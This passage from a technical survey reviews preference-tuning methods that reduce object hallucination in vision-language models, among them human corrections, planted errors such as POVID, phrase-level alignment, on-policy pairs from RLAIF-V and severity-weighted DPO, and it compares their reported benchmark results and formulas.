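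## Pairs that differ only in the error

In the pair "a knife and a plate" and "a knife and a fork", one word separates the right answer from the wrong one. But when a model writes two longer descriptions of a photograph, they usually differ in length, tone and wording as well as accuracy, and DPO trains on all of these differences. Several teams have therefore built pairs in which one answer is an edited copy of the other. Either people correct a model's mistakes, or another model inserts mistakes into an answer presumed to be correct.

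### What a pair teaches besides accuracy

Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Yp is the behaviour people want, such as accuracy. Ys is a shallow bias, a feature that tends to accompany the preferred answers but played no part in anyone's judgment. Yn is random variation in wording.

Suppose the preferred answer is "A plate sits beside the knife, creating an inviting scene" and the rejected one is "There is a knife next to a fork". The choice of "plate" over "fork" belongs to Yp. If inviting scenes turn up mostly in preferred answers, that phrase belongs to Ys, and the model can lower its loss by writing about inviting scenes without getting better at recognising plates. The choice between "beside" and "next to" belongs to Yn. Neither wording is consistently preferred, so the difference adds noise rather than misleading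 the model, which then needs more pairs to learn Yp.

Long answers are also hard to rank because each has its own strengths and mistakes. Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually cannot agree on which is better. Even a clear ranking may not reveal the right answer. If both descriptions misread a clock, choosing the better one does not provide the correct time. A correction does, and because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged, it also removes most of Ys and Yn.

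The work of Razin and colleagues suggests that preference tuning is most likely to make the preferred answer less probable when the two answers in a pair are nearly identical.

### Human corrections

Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction-tuning dataset and some written by GPT-4, and had Muffin answer them. Annotators rewrote the wrong segments of each answer and left everything else as it was. The corrected version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%. CHAIR counts only wrong objects, so it would miss more than half of these mistakes.

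Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a wrong noun counts no more than the article before it. Yu and colleagues replace that sum with a weighted score:

score(y) = (1 ÷ N) × [Σ ln p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ ln p(corrected tokens)]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens

They set γ to 5. If an answer has 64 tokens and annotators corrected 5 of them, the corrected tokens carry 8% of the weight in the ordinary sum and 30% in the weighted score (25 ÷ 84). Dividing by N keeps an answer's length from affecting its score. It also makes the score a per-token average, so the β of 0.5 in this study isn't comparable with a β of 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

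The weighting mattered less than the corrections. After weighted training, annotators found hallucinations in only three fewer of the 146 test answers than after plain DPO on the same pairs.

The full recipe helped on some other benchmarks but not on all of them. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 300 MSCOCO photographs. LLaVA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues used for the first LLaVA, has 90 questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers.

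| | Muffin | After training | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 50.5 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench: wrong object mentions (%) | 24.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| MMHal-Bench: informativeness | 33.4 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench: conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench: detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | 102.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench: complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | 106.7 |

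The trained model hallucinates objects at about the same low rate as GPT-4V, but Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's answers mention 2.1 times as many objects. The trained model's scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell below Muffin's, though they consider its overall helpfulness comparable. In a table that Wang and colleagues compiled from other papers, the trained model covers 46.1% of the objects in AMBER's images, against 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The table has no figure for Muffin, so we can't tell from it whether training lowered the coverage.

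To see whether the trained model still relied on typical scenes, Yu and colleagues compared how often it invented common objects overall and in places where people expect them, such as a chair in a living room. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the expected setting raised the hallucination rate by 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and only 1.7 for the trained model. The team credits the human corrections with making the model more robust to such associations. But the trained model also hallucinated much less everywhere. Its rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, so a typical scene raised both models' rates by a little over 40%.

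Muffin also appeared to learn more from each correction than from each ranking. The team replaced its own data with 2,200 human comparisons from Sun and colleagues and found that about 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as ten times that number of comparisons. But the two datasets differ in other ways. The corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons ranked another model's answers.

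That difference may matter, because the corrections helped other models less. When the team applied its data and method to LLaVA, the share of answers with a hallucination fell by a relative 5.9%, compared with 25.7% for Muffin. A year later, some of the same researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections, which cut the share of its descriptions with an invented object from 54.5% to 28.5% (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *RLAIF-V*). When they instead used pairs of answers that LLaVA-1.5 itself had written to the same prompts, the share fell to 10.1%. Replacing the preferred answers in those pairs with the human-corrected ones raised the share to 25.7%.

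Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the human-corrected answers introduced shallow patterns into the data. If so, editing doesn't completely remove such patterns, since the model can learn to recognise the editor's style.

### Planted errors

POVID, a method from Zhou and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with answers that it treats as correct and automatically generates the rejected ones in two stages.

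For the first stage, the team drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, including captions, simple questions and reasoning tasks. The existing answers became the preferred ones. GPT-4V received the image, the question and the answer, and wrote a version that kept the main meaning but was wrong for that image. For captions, the prompt suggests three kinds of error:

- objects that often appear in such a scene but are absent from this one
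- wrong numbers of things, or wrong relations between them
- wrong attributes, such as a different colour

If a question has a short answer, GPT-4V changes the answer. If the question needs reasoning, GPT-4V divides the answer into a reason and a result, inserts an error in the reason, and changes the result only if the error requires it.

One of the paper's examples describes two men in a small boat, one standing and one rowing, with a television on board. GPT-4V's version adds fishing poles, has the standing man sit down, and has both men watch the television. It also leaves out one man's headscarf and changes the closing words from "leisurely activity" to "relaxing day on the water", so even this example differs in more than the planted errors.

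The second stage brings out the model's own errors by adding noise to the image during training. If m is the original image and ε is random noise, the image after k steps is

mₖ = √ξ̄ₖ × m + √(1 − ξ̄ₖ) × ε, where ξ̄ₖ = ξ₀ × ξ₁ × … × ξₖ

Each ξ lies between 0 and 1, so the image fades as k increases. When ξ̄ₖ is 0.75, for example, the result is 0.87 times the image plus 0.5 times the noise. Zhou and colleagues use 500 steps and want the picture to remain easy for people to recognise. The schedule in the appendix gives values of ξ below 0.005, which would erase the image almost at once, so these are presumably values of 1 − ξ, the amount of noise added at each step.

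The procedure then builds a rejected answer one token at a time. At each position, it gives the model the noisy image and the preferred answer up to that point, and records the most likely next token. Suppose the preferred answer is "There are a knife and a plate". After "There are a knife and a", the model may predict "fork" from the noisy image, because forks often appear with knives in its training text. With more noise, it predicts "pixel", which doesn't show which objects it associates with tables. Each prediction is based on the preferred text instead of earlier predictions, so one mistake does not lead to others, and most of the rejected answer matches the preferred one. Some differences will be harmless, such as "beside" for "next to", and training will discourage those as well.

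The combined loss compares the preferred answer y⁺ with both the GPT-4V version yᵗ and the noisy-image version yⁿ:

R(y, m) = ln(π(y | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y | m, q))

loss = −ln σ(α × R(y⁺, m) − β₁ × R(yᵗ, m) − β₂ × R(yⁿ, mₖ))

The last term uses the noisy image, so it makes "fork" less likely when the image is noisy. The method relies on this effect carrying over to clean images. The formula is also no longer strictly DPO, because DPO's derivation depends on both answers having the same input.

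Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for three epochs on the planted errors alone and then for one epoch with the combined loss. They used adapters of rank 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Their table of settings omits α, β₁ and β₂. They report a training time of about six hours on one A100 processor in the main text but 20 hours in the appendix.

The reported CHAIRs fell from 66.8 to 31.8, and CHAIRi from 12.7 to 5.4. The ablation shows what each kind of rejected answer contributed. The version of LLaVA-Bench used here is a later one with 60 questions.

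| Rejected answers | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE | MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 | 63.4 |
| From noisy images only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 | 66.9 |
| With planted errors only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 | 67.5 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 | 68.7 |

The planted errors account for most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues write that image noise improves every benchmark, but noise alone lowered the POPE score. The full method also gained 1.3 to 2.0 points on three general tests (ScienceQA, MM-Vet and MMBench). The paper doesn't report object coverage, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop in CHAIR came from naming fewer objects.

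### Later measurements of POVID

Other measurements of POVID found much smaller gains. The closest to the original comes from *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. Its scores for POVID match the original ones on all the shared benchmarks except CHAIR. In the original paper, POVID scored 31.8 on CHAIRs, where lower is better, and a model trained on the human corrections scored 44.6. In the follow-up, POVID did worse than the model trained on those corrections, with 35.2 against 29.7.

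In their comparison table, Wang and colleagues list scores of 48.1 and 24.4 for POVID on the two Object HalBench measures, against 53.6 and 25.2 for untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. They quote these scores from other papers and warn that the scores are not directly comparable with their own. *RLAIF-V* lists the same two scores for POVID, so the two tables should not count as independent evidence.

Lee (2026) ran the most recent check in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, which is mainly about how preference tuning affects object coverage. Lee had each model describe 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail and scored the descriptions with CHAIR.

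| Measurement | CHAIRs, untuned | CHAIRs, POVID | CHAIRi, untuned | CHAIRi, POVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 66.8 | 31.8 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Zhou, Fan and colleagues | 48.8 | 35.2 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues (Object HalBench) | 54.5 | 48.1 | 27.8 | 24.4 |
| Lee | 47.2 | 58.0 | 14.39 | 13.67 |

Lee's gain in CHAIRi is 0.72 points, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 2.04, so it may be zero. The share of descriptions with an invented object went up. The tuned model wrote slightly longer descriptions (96.9 words instead of 89.7) and covered slightly more objects (81.4% instead of 80.5%), which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Length probably can't explain everything, since on AMBER the share of wrong objects rose from 7.5% to 9.8% while coverage barely changed.

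Different prompts and length limits could explain part of the disagreement. The original paper's untuned model has an unusually high CHAIRs but a fairly low CHAIRi, which suggests that it wrote long descriptions mentioning many objects. Still, the method halves hallucination in one setup and doesn't clearly reduce it in another, so these results are a poor basis for predicting its effect in a third.

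The reported baseline score also affects whether a method appears to help. POVID scores 2.08 on MMHal-Bench both in the table by Wang and colleagues and in *RLAIF-V*. Wang and colleagues list untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2.11, which makes POVID look slightly harmful, while *RLAIF-V* lists it at 1.86, which makes POVID look helpful.

POVID does better on yes/no questions. *RLAIF-V* reports that it answers 82.9% of AMBER's questions correctly, against 73.5% for the untuned model. However, human judges found hallucinations in about the same share of the two models' free-form answers (67.8% and 67.1%). AMBER's questions cover attributes and relations as well as objects, and planted errors in attributes and relations may have helped in ways that CHAIR can't detect.

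In the attention maps, the tuned model puts more weight on the image, but the maps cover only two examples, too few to establish a general change. Greater attention to image tokens also does not prove that their content determines the answer.

Lee tested this more directly by measuring how tuning changed the log-probability of each object word in descriptions written by the untuned model. With the correct photograph, POVID raised the average log-probability of real objects by 0.12 and lowered that of invented ones by 0.30, a gap of 0.42. Lee then scored the same descriptions with unrelated photographs. The gap grew to 1.04, though it should have shrunk if the tuned model were checking words against the picture. The model had apparently learned to use the surrounding text to predict which words are likely to be wrong, which fits the attention maps poorly.

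The way POVID builds its pairs may explain this result. The preferred answers come from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, which LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on, while GPT-4V wrote the changes in the rejected answers. In many pairs, the model can therefore tell the two answers apart by how familiar they are, without using the photograph. Zhou, Fan and colleagues similarly criticise preference data from other models or from people, saying that the target model may easily recognise which answer it should prefer.

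### When the "correct" answer is wrong

POVID's preferred answers are not reliably correct either, because GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the photographs. Yu and colleagues say that writing from text annotations inevitably introduces hallucinations, but they don't measure how many. In the boat example, the preferred answer says the men might be on "a city river or a busy waterway", though the photograph may support neither guess.

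DPO offers some protection against a mistake that appears in both answers. If the original invents a chair and GPT-4V keeps it, the chair contributes little to the difference between the two answers. But if the original calls a spoon a fork and GPT-4V happens to change "fork" to "spoon", the pair trains the model to prefer the error. GPT-4V is prompted to write a caption that is wrong for the image, but no later step checks that the caption is wrong.

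The noisy-image stage is more vulnerable to errors in the preferred answers. If the preferred answer contains "fork" where the picture shows a spoon, and the model correctly predicts "spoon" despite the noise, "spoon" becomes part of the rejected answer. Anyone using existing instruction data this way should first have a person or a capable vision model check the preferred answers against the images, and then check that the planted errors are false.

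Yu and colleagues also blame noisy web captions, but their evidence for this is indirect. The benefit of training on VQAv2 could come from repairing the effects of bad captions, but they did not compare models trained on clean captions with models trained on noisy ones.

They tested random cropping, which can cut a described object out of the picture. When they allowed cropping during training, the share of answers with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. Position errors nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 13.7% of answers, as expected if a crop moves the left side of a scene to the middle. Invented objects became slightly less common, falling from 21.9% to 18.5%. That is a difference of only five answers out of 146, but it doesn't support the idea that cropping teaches a model to invent objects. The evidence against cropping is strongest for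 position errors, and developers can turn cropping off without any drawback.

### Training on the altered phrase alone

One practical advantage of planted errors is that the developer knows exactly where they are. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) use this to tune their HALVA models only on the phrases that changed. They argue that a loss over the whole answer gives a coarse signal and can damage skills unrelated to hallucination.

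Their images come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, wrote the correct descriptions using both the images and the annotations, so it could check details that GPT-4 could not. The team created the wrong versions by replacing objects, attributes, actions and places with plausible alternatives. Some alternatives came from lists of things that often appear together, and others from a language model. In one example, "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress". The team also reused a small set of yes/no questions from Zhao and colleagues and reversed the answers. The full set has 21,500 pairs.

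Let P(cᵢ) be the probability of the correct phrase at the i-th change, given the text before it, and P(hᵢ) the probability of the altered phrase in its own text. With n changes in the answer, the loss is

alignment loss = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ −ln(P(cᵢ) ÷ (P(cᵢ) + P(hᵢ)))

Unchanged words appear in this formula only as context. The formula also has no reference model, so the loss depends on how likely the model currently is to make each mistake. If the model gives "fork" about seven times the probability of "plate", as in the earlier DPO example, the loss is 2.13. If it gives "plate" nine times the probability of "fork", the loss is only 0.11. DPO would start at 0.693 in both cases. The phrase loss therefore concentrates training on mistakes the model is prone to make.

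The formula doesn't stop "plate" and "fork" from both losing probability to "spoon". To limit such side effects, Sarkar and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the original model:

drift penalty = Σⱼ π_ref(tⱼ) × (ln π_ref(tⱼ) − ln π(tⱼ))

total loss = alignment loss + α × drift penalty

The sum is over the tokens tⱼ of a correct reference answer, each conditioned on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. With α at 0.01, the model moved far from its starting point. An α of 0.4 worked best for the seven-billion-parameter version. The team froze the encoder and connector, and training took 1.5 to 3 hours on four A100 processors.

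The table shows three models' scores before and after training. VILA-1.5, another open multimodal model, uses a different encoder and a higher image resolution.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VILA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs | 50.0 → 41.4 | 47.2 → 45.4 | 33.0 → 30.0 |
| AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | 36.4 → 32.2 | 30.5 → 30.4 | 56.1 → 54.2 |
| AMBER: object coverage (%) | 51.0 → 53.0 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 63.3 → 63.9 |
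| AMBER: yes/no questions (F1) | 74.7 → 83.4 | 73.1 → 86.5 | 82.2 → 87.9 |
| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate (%) | 54 → 54 | 50 → 45 | 46 → 45 |

All three models hallucinated less on AMBER and also named more of the objects in the images, so they did not gain accuracy there by saying less. Their general skills also barely changed. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.5 on VQAv2 before and after training, and its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, went from 58.3 to 58.2. The model that Zhao and colleagues had trained with DPO scored lower on both, at 77.6 and 56.7.

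The reduction in hallucinated descriptions is modest, though, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B it almost disappears on AMBER. Even the CHAIR result for the smaller LLaVA needs some caution, because its descriptions became about 8% shorter and Sarkar and colleagues took the untuned model's score from another team's paper.

The gains on yes/no questions are much larger, but they may partly come from the model answering "yes" less often. The training data includes reversed yes/no answers, and LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" too often on HallusionBench. After training, the seven-billion-parameter model's bias towards "yes" on that benchmark fell from 0.31 to 0.17, where zero means no bias, while its accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 49.0%.

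## Pairs drawn from the model's own answers

Editing keeps the two answers in a pair close to each other, but not necessarily close to anything the model would write. For example, a person might correct "a knife and a fork" to "a butter knife resting against a porcelain plate". LLaVA would almost never produce those words, so DPO has to promote an answer that is very unlikely under the reference model. The model may also learn to tell the answers apart by the corrector's style instead of by what the photograph shows. Several teams therefore have the model write one or both answers and use a judge, usually another model, to pick the better one.

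### Why unlikely answers teach little

An answer is on-policy if the model in training would be likely to produce it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO depends heavily on such answers. Their first reason is the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the model in training gives an answer some probability and the reference model gives it almost none, the penalty is large, and it goes to infinity as the reference model's probability goes to zero. They conclude that DPO can never teach the model such an answer.

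Their second reason is that DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows, because their size is proportional to β × σ(−margin). Suppose β is 0.1, the model's own wrong answer has a log-probability of −20, and a corrected answer written by GPT-4V has −60. Training raises the corrected answer to −30 and leaves the wrong one at −20. The margin is now 0.1 × 30 = 3, and σ(−3) is 0.047, so updates have less than a tenth of their original strength. But the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the wrong answer as the corrected one.

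Language models give every answer some probability, though, so "never" is too strong. The penalty is finite and grows only with the logarithm of the answer's improbability. Any particular long description also has a tiny probability, even one the model has just written, so a fixed threshold can't separate answers the model would write from answers it wouldn't. DPO can still make the rejected answer less likely without learning the preferred one.

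The measurements support a weaker version of the claim. Yang and colleagues tracked the average log-probability per token of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, and found that ordinary DPO barely changed it.

### Corrections and rankings from stronger models

HA-DPO, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from the model's own mistakes. The model described 2,000 images from Visual Genome. GPT-4 then checked each description against the image's human annotations, marked the hallucinated sentences and corrected them.

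At this point the rejected answers were in the model's style and the preferred ones were in GPT-4's. Training on these pairs made the model less and less fluent, until it repeated the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions. The team therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both answers in each pair. Three rounds of rewriting produced 6,000 accurate and 6,000 hallucinated descriptions, and the team added about 10,000 pairs in question-and-answer form.

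Rewriting the answers stops the model from telling them apart by style, but *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) criticizes the approach because neither answer then sounds like the model. Adding 6,000 pairs closer to LLaVA's own output to about 4,400 HA-DPO samples significantly reduced hallucination, although some of the gain may come from the extra data.

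HA-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5-7B modestly. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 36.7% to 34.0%, and F1 on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 81.8 to 82.5. MiniGPT-4, another open model, improved far more on POPE's random questions, from 51.1% to 86.1% accuracy. But before tuning it answered "yes" to 98.7% of them, so most of the gain may have come from answering "yes" less often. When Yang and colleagues retested the released HA-DPO version of LLaVA on AMBER, 35.6% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 34.7% for the untuned model.

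Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, ranked answers instead of correcting them. They collected 80,000 instructions, and four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 answered each one. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. In each pair of answers to the same instruction, the one with the higher average rating became the preferred one, so four answers could yield up to six pairs.

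Averaging the ratings can favor answers that hallucinate more. An answer rated 5, 3 and 5 averages 4.33 and beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.00, even though the second is more faithful to the image.

Training on these pairs raised the MMHal-Bench score of Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, from 2.89 to 3.02. In a second run, the team ignored the ratings and always preferred GPT-4V's answer. This lowered the score to 2.81, even though GPT-4V had rated its own answers highest, with an average of 4.70 against 3.98 for the next best model. Such a drop would be expected under the on-policy argument, since GPT-4V's answers are probably the ones Qwen is least likely to write. But when GPT-4V's answer is always preferred, Qwen can also lower its loss by imitating GPT-4V's style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

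### Checking one claim at a time

In RLAIF-V, Yu, Zhang and colleagues take both answers from the model in training. It answers the same question about the same image several times with different random seeds, so the answers share a style. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims, leaves out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger open model, answers the questions. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", it rejects the claim, and

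score of an answer = −(number of rejected claims)

Suppose a photograph shows a white plate on a wooden table, with a knife to its right and a glass of water behind it. The model writes two captions:

- Caption A: "A white plate sits on a wooden table with a knife to its right. Behind it is a glass of wine."
- Caption B: "A white plate sits on a wooden table between a knife and a fork. Behind it is a vase of flowers."

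With invented probabilities, the judge's verdicts might look like this:

| Caption | Claim | True? | "Yes" | "No" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The plate is white | Yes | 0.97 | 0.03 | Accepted |
| A | The table is wooden | Yes | 0.94 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| A | A knife is to the right of the plate | Yes | 0.81 | 0.19 | Accepted |
| A | A glass of wine is behind the plate | No | 0.58 | 0.42 | Accepted |
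| B | The plate is white | Yes | 0.97 | 0.03 | Accepted |
| B | The table is wooden | Yes | 0.94 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| B | A knife is beside the plate | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 | Accepted |
| B | A fork is beside the plate | No | 0.22 | 0.78 | Rejected |
| B | A vase of flowers is behind the plate | No | 0.04 | 0.96 | Rejected |

Caption A scores 0 and caption B scores −2, so A becomes the preferred answer. The order is right, since A has one error and B has two. Training on the pair discourages B's errors, the fork and the vase, but it also encourages A's error, the wine.

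A third caption, "A plate on a table", would also score 0 and beat caption B. To avoid rewarding such answers, the team drops pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until the preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. This removes the advantage of short answers, but vague answers still have one.

The full procedure has four rounds of 4,000 instructions each. Every round collects new answers from the latest version of the model, so the data reflect its current output. On eight A100 processors, collecting the data took 48 hours and training took six.

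After training, human judges found hallucinations in 44.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, down from 67.1%. In the retest by Yang and colleagues, the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 16.2%, while coverage fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs from different sources to find out what splitting contributes. People checked whether the preferred answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement.

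| Pairs | Human agreement | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, LLaVA-NeXT judging claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Own answers, LLaVA-NeXT judging whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Own answers, smaller model judging claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Many models' answers, GPT-4V rating them (the Silkie data) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Judging whole answers barely improved on the untuned model's rate of 54.5%. The last two rows are good evidence for using on-policy data. The smaller judge's labels were slightly less accurate than GPT-4V's, but the model learned more from them, apparently because they were for its own answers.

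In the same study, pairs generated by OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. This counts against a strict version of the argument, since training on another model's answers can evidently help a lot, at least if that model writes in a similar way.

OmniLMM also served as its own judge, without information from a stronger model about what was in the pictures. The share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and the share of its answers in which human judges found hallucinations fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. It must often have rejected its own claims, as the alignment account predicts. The result would be more convincing with a measure of object coverage, which the study doesn't report.

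### Scoring answers by their similarity to the image

CSR, the method in Zhou, Fan and colleagues, needs no large judge. The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and every candidate s gets a score:

R(s) = λ × R_I(s) + (1 − λ) × R_T(s)

R_T is the probability that the model gives the sentence. R_I is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, or zero if the similarity is negative. The procedure continues from the best and the worst candidates, and the complete answers with the highest and lowest totals form the pair. The team used about 13,000 prompts and repeated the process three times, using the model from the previous round as the new reference.

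The two scores have very different scales. A 15-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 gets an R_T of only 0.035, while two sentences can easily differ by a whole point in R_I. With the formula as printed, the CLIP score determines nearly every comparison unless λ is tiny. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which the untuned model averaged 66.6 over all the benchmarks, and tuning raised this to 67.5 with similarity alone, 68.5 with probability alone and 72.4 with both. The team may have rescaled one of the scores. Because the total adds up scores that are never negative, it can also favour answers with more sentences.

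CSR reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 48.8% to 21.0%. A simpler method, in which the model rated its own answers without CLIP, reduced it to 24.0%, so most of the improvement on this measure doesn't require CLIP's similarity score. Neither figure is reported alongside object coverage, the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions.

### Giving serious errors more weight

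An invented person is usually a more serious error than a wrong shade of blue, so *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) accounts for severity in both the labels and the loss. GPT-4 and GPT-4V labelled each sentence of the model's answers with the type of error, a reason and a severity score: 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error and 3 for one that changes how a reader understands the scene. The team trained an open model, InternVL, to produce such labels. InternVL then marked the errors in new answers, and LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote those answers. The rewritten answer y⁺ became the preferred one and the original y⁻ the rejected one.

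Their method, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log ratio by its average severity S:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺) ÷ π_ref(y⁺)) − S × ln(π(y⁻) ÷ π_ref(y⁻))])

Correct sentences score 0. A five-sentence description with an invented person (3) and a wrong colour (1) has S = (3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, and one with only the wrong colour has S = 0.2. Ordinary DPO corresponds to S = 1, so for descriptions like these the formula mainly weakens the push against mild errors rather than strengthening the push against serious ones.

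The weighting made little difference. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 46.3% to 6.7%, and adding the weighting lowered it to 5.3%. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% before training to 47.8% with DPO and 47.3% with the weighting. Finding the errors mattered far more, since the pairs produced when LLaVA rewrote answers without the detector's labels only brought the rate down to 42.1%.

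Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 pairs would cost $4,800 with human annotators (about 30 cents a pair), $1,600 with GPT-4V (about 10 cents) and $600 with their own pipeline (about 4 cents).

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures severity partly by testing whether the model can recognise its own errors. GPT-4V finds the wrong sentences, and the model then judges whether each one contains a hallucination. A sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognises the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it fails even with the explanation. The score is then adjusted for the number and type of errors.

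These questions resemble the diagnostic tests for unused information, but the weighting is questionable because it most emphasizes errors that the model can't detect even after an explanation. The model may lack the visual information needed to detect them, which makes them the least suitable for preference tuning.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

A developer who wants a stronger model's corrections can also make them more likely before DPO begins. This is the idea behind OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment), the method that Yang and colleagues built on their argument. It has four steps:

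1. The model answers 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V data. The preferred answers in those data serve as reference answers.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and the reference answer, rates the severity of the errors in each sentence, and changes as little as possible to correct them.
3. The model goes through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and the reference answers.
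4. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model and goes through four epochs of DPO. The corrected and reference answers are preferred, and the model's original answers are rejected.

The loss in the last step gives more weight to sentences with serious errors. It also includes an anchor on the preferred answers and a term that compares the original image with a damaged copy.

In the ablation, the team ran each kind of training alone and then both together. These are the percentages on AMBER:

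| Training | 7B: hallucination | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning alone did about as well as DPO on the smaller model and better on the larger one, and it raised coverage in both. Schulman has argued that imitation can teach a model to invent details. Here it reduced invention, perhaps because GPT-4V kept its corrections close to what the model had written.

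The table also gives rough evidence that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective. If DPO reduced hallucination by the same proportion with or without fine-tuning, the rates with both methods would be about 15.1% and 18.5%, but they are 11.6% and 12.8%. But coverage also fell more. On the larger model, DPO lowered it by 1.5 points when used alone and by 5.8 points after fine-tuning, so some of the extra reduction in hallucination probably comes from naming fewer objects.

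Yang and colleagues also measured how much each training stage changed the smaller model, using the average KL divergence per token on the 200 revised answers. Ordinary DPO moved it by 0.039. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.276, and the DPO that followed added only 0.025. DPO changed the model little in either case, and fine-tuning produced most of the shift toward the corrected answers.

This doesn't prove that likelihood under the reference model is the reason, because fine-tuning also gives the model two more epochs of training on accurate answers. A useful control would be to fine-tune on accurate answers to other prompts and then run DPO on the same pairs.

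The OPA-DPO abstract reports an additional reduction of 13.26% on AMBER compared with the best earlier method, RLAIF-V. This figure is the 4.6-point difference between RLAIF-V's 16.2% and OPA-DPO's 11.6%, divided by the untuned model's 34.7%. OPA-DPO needed fewer samples than RLAIF-V, but it started from RLAIF-V's preferred answers. RLAIF-V kept more coverage (50.4% against 47.9%) and had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (38% against 45%). OPA-DPO also made the model less likely to answer "yes". On POPE's adversarial questions, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

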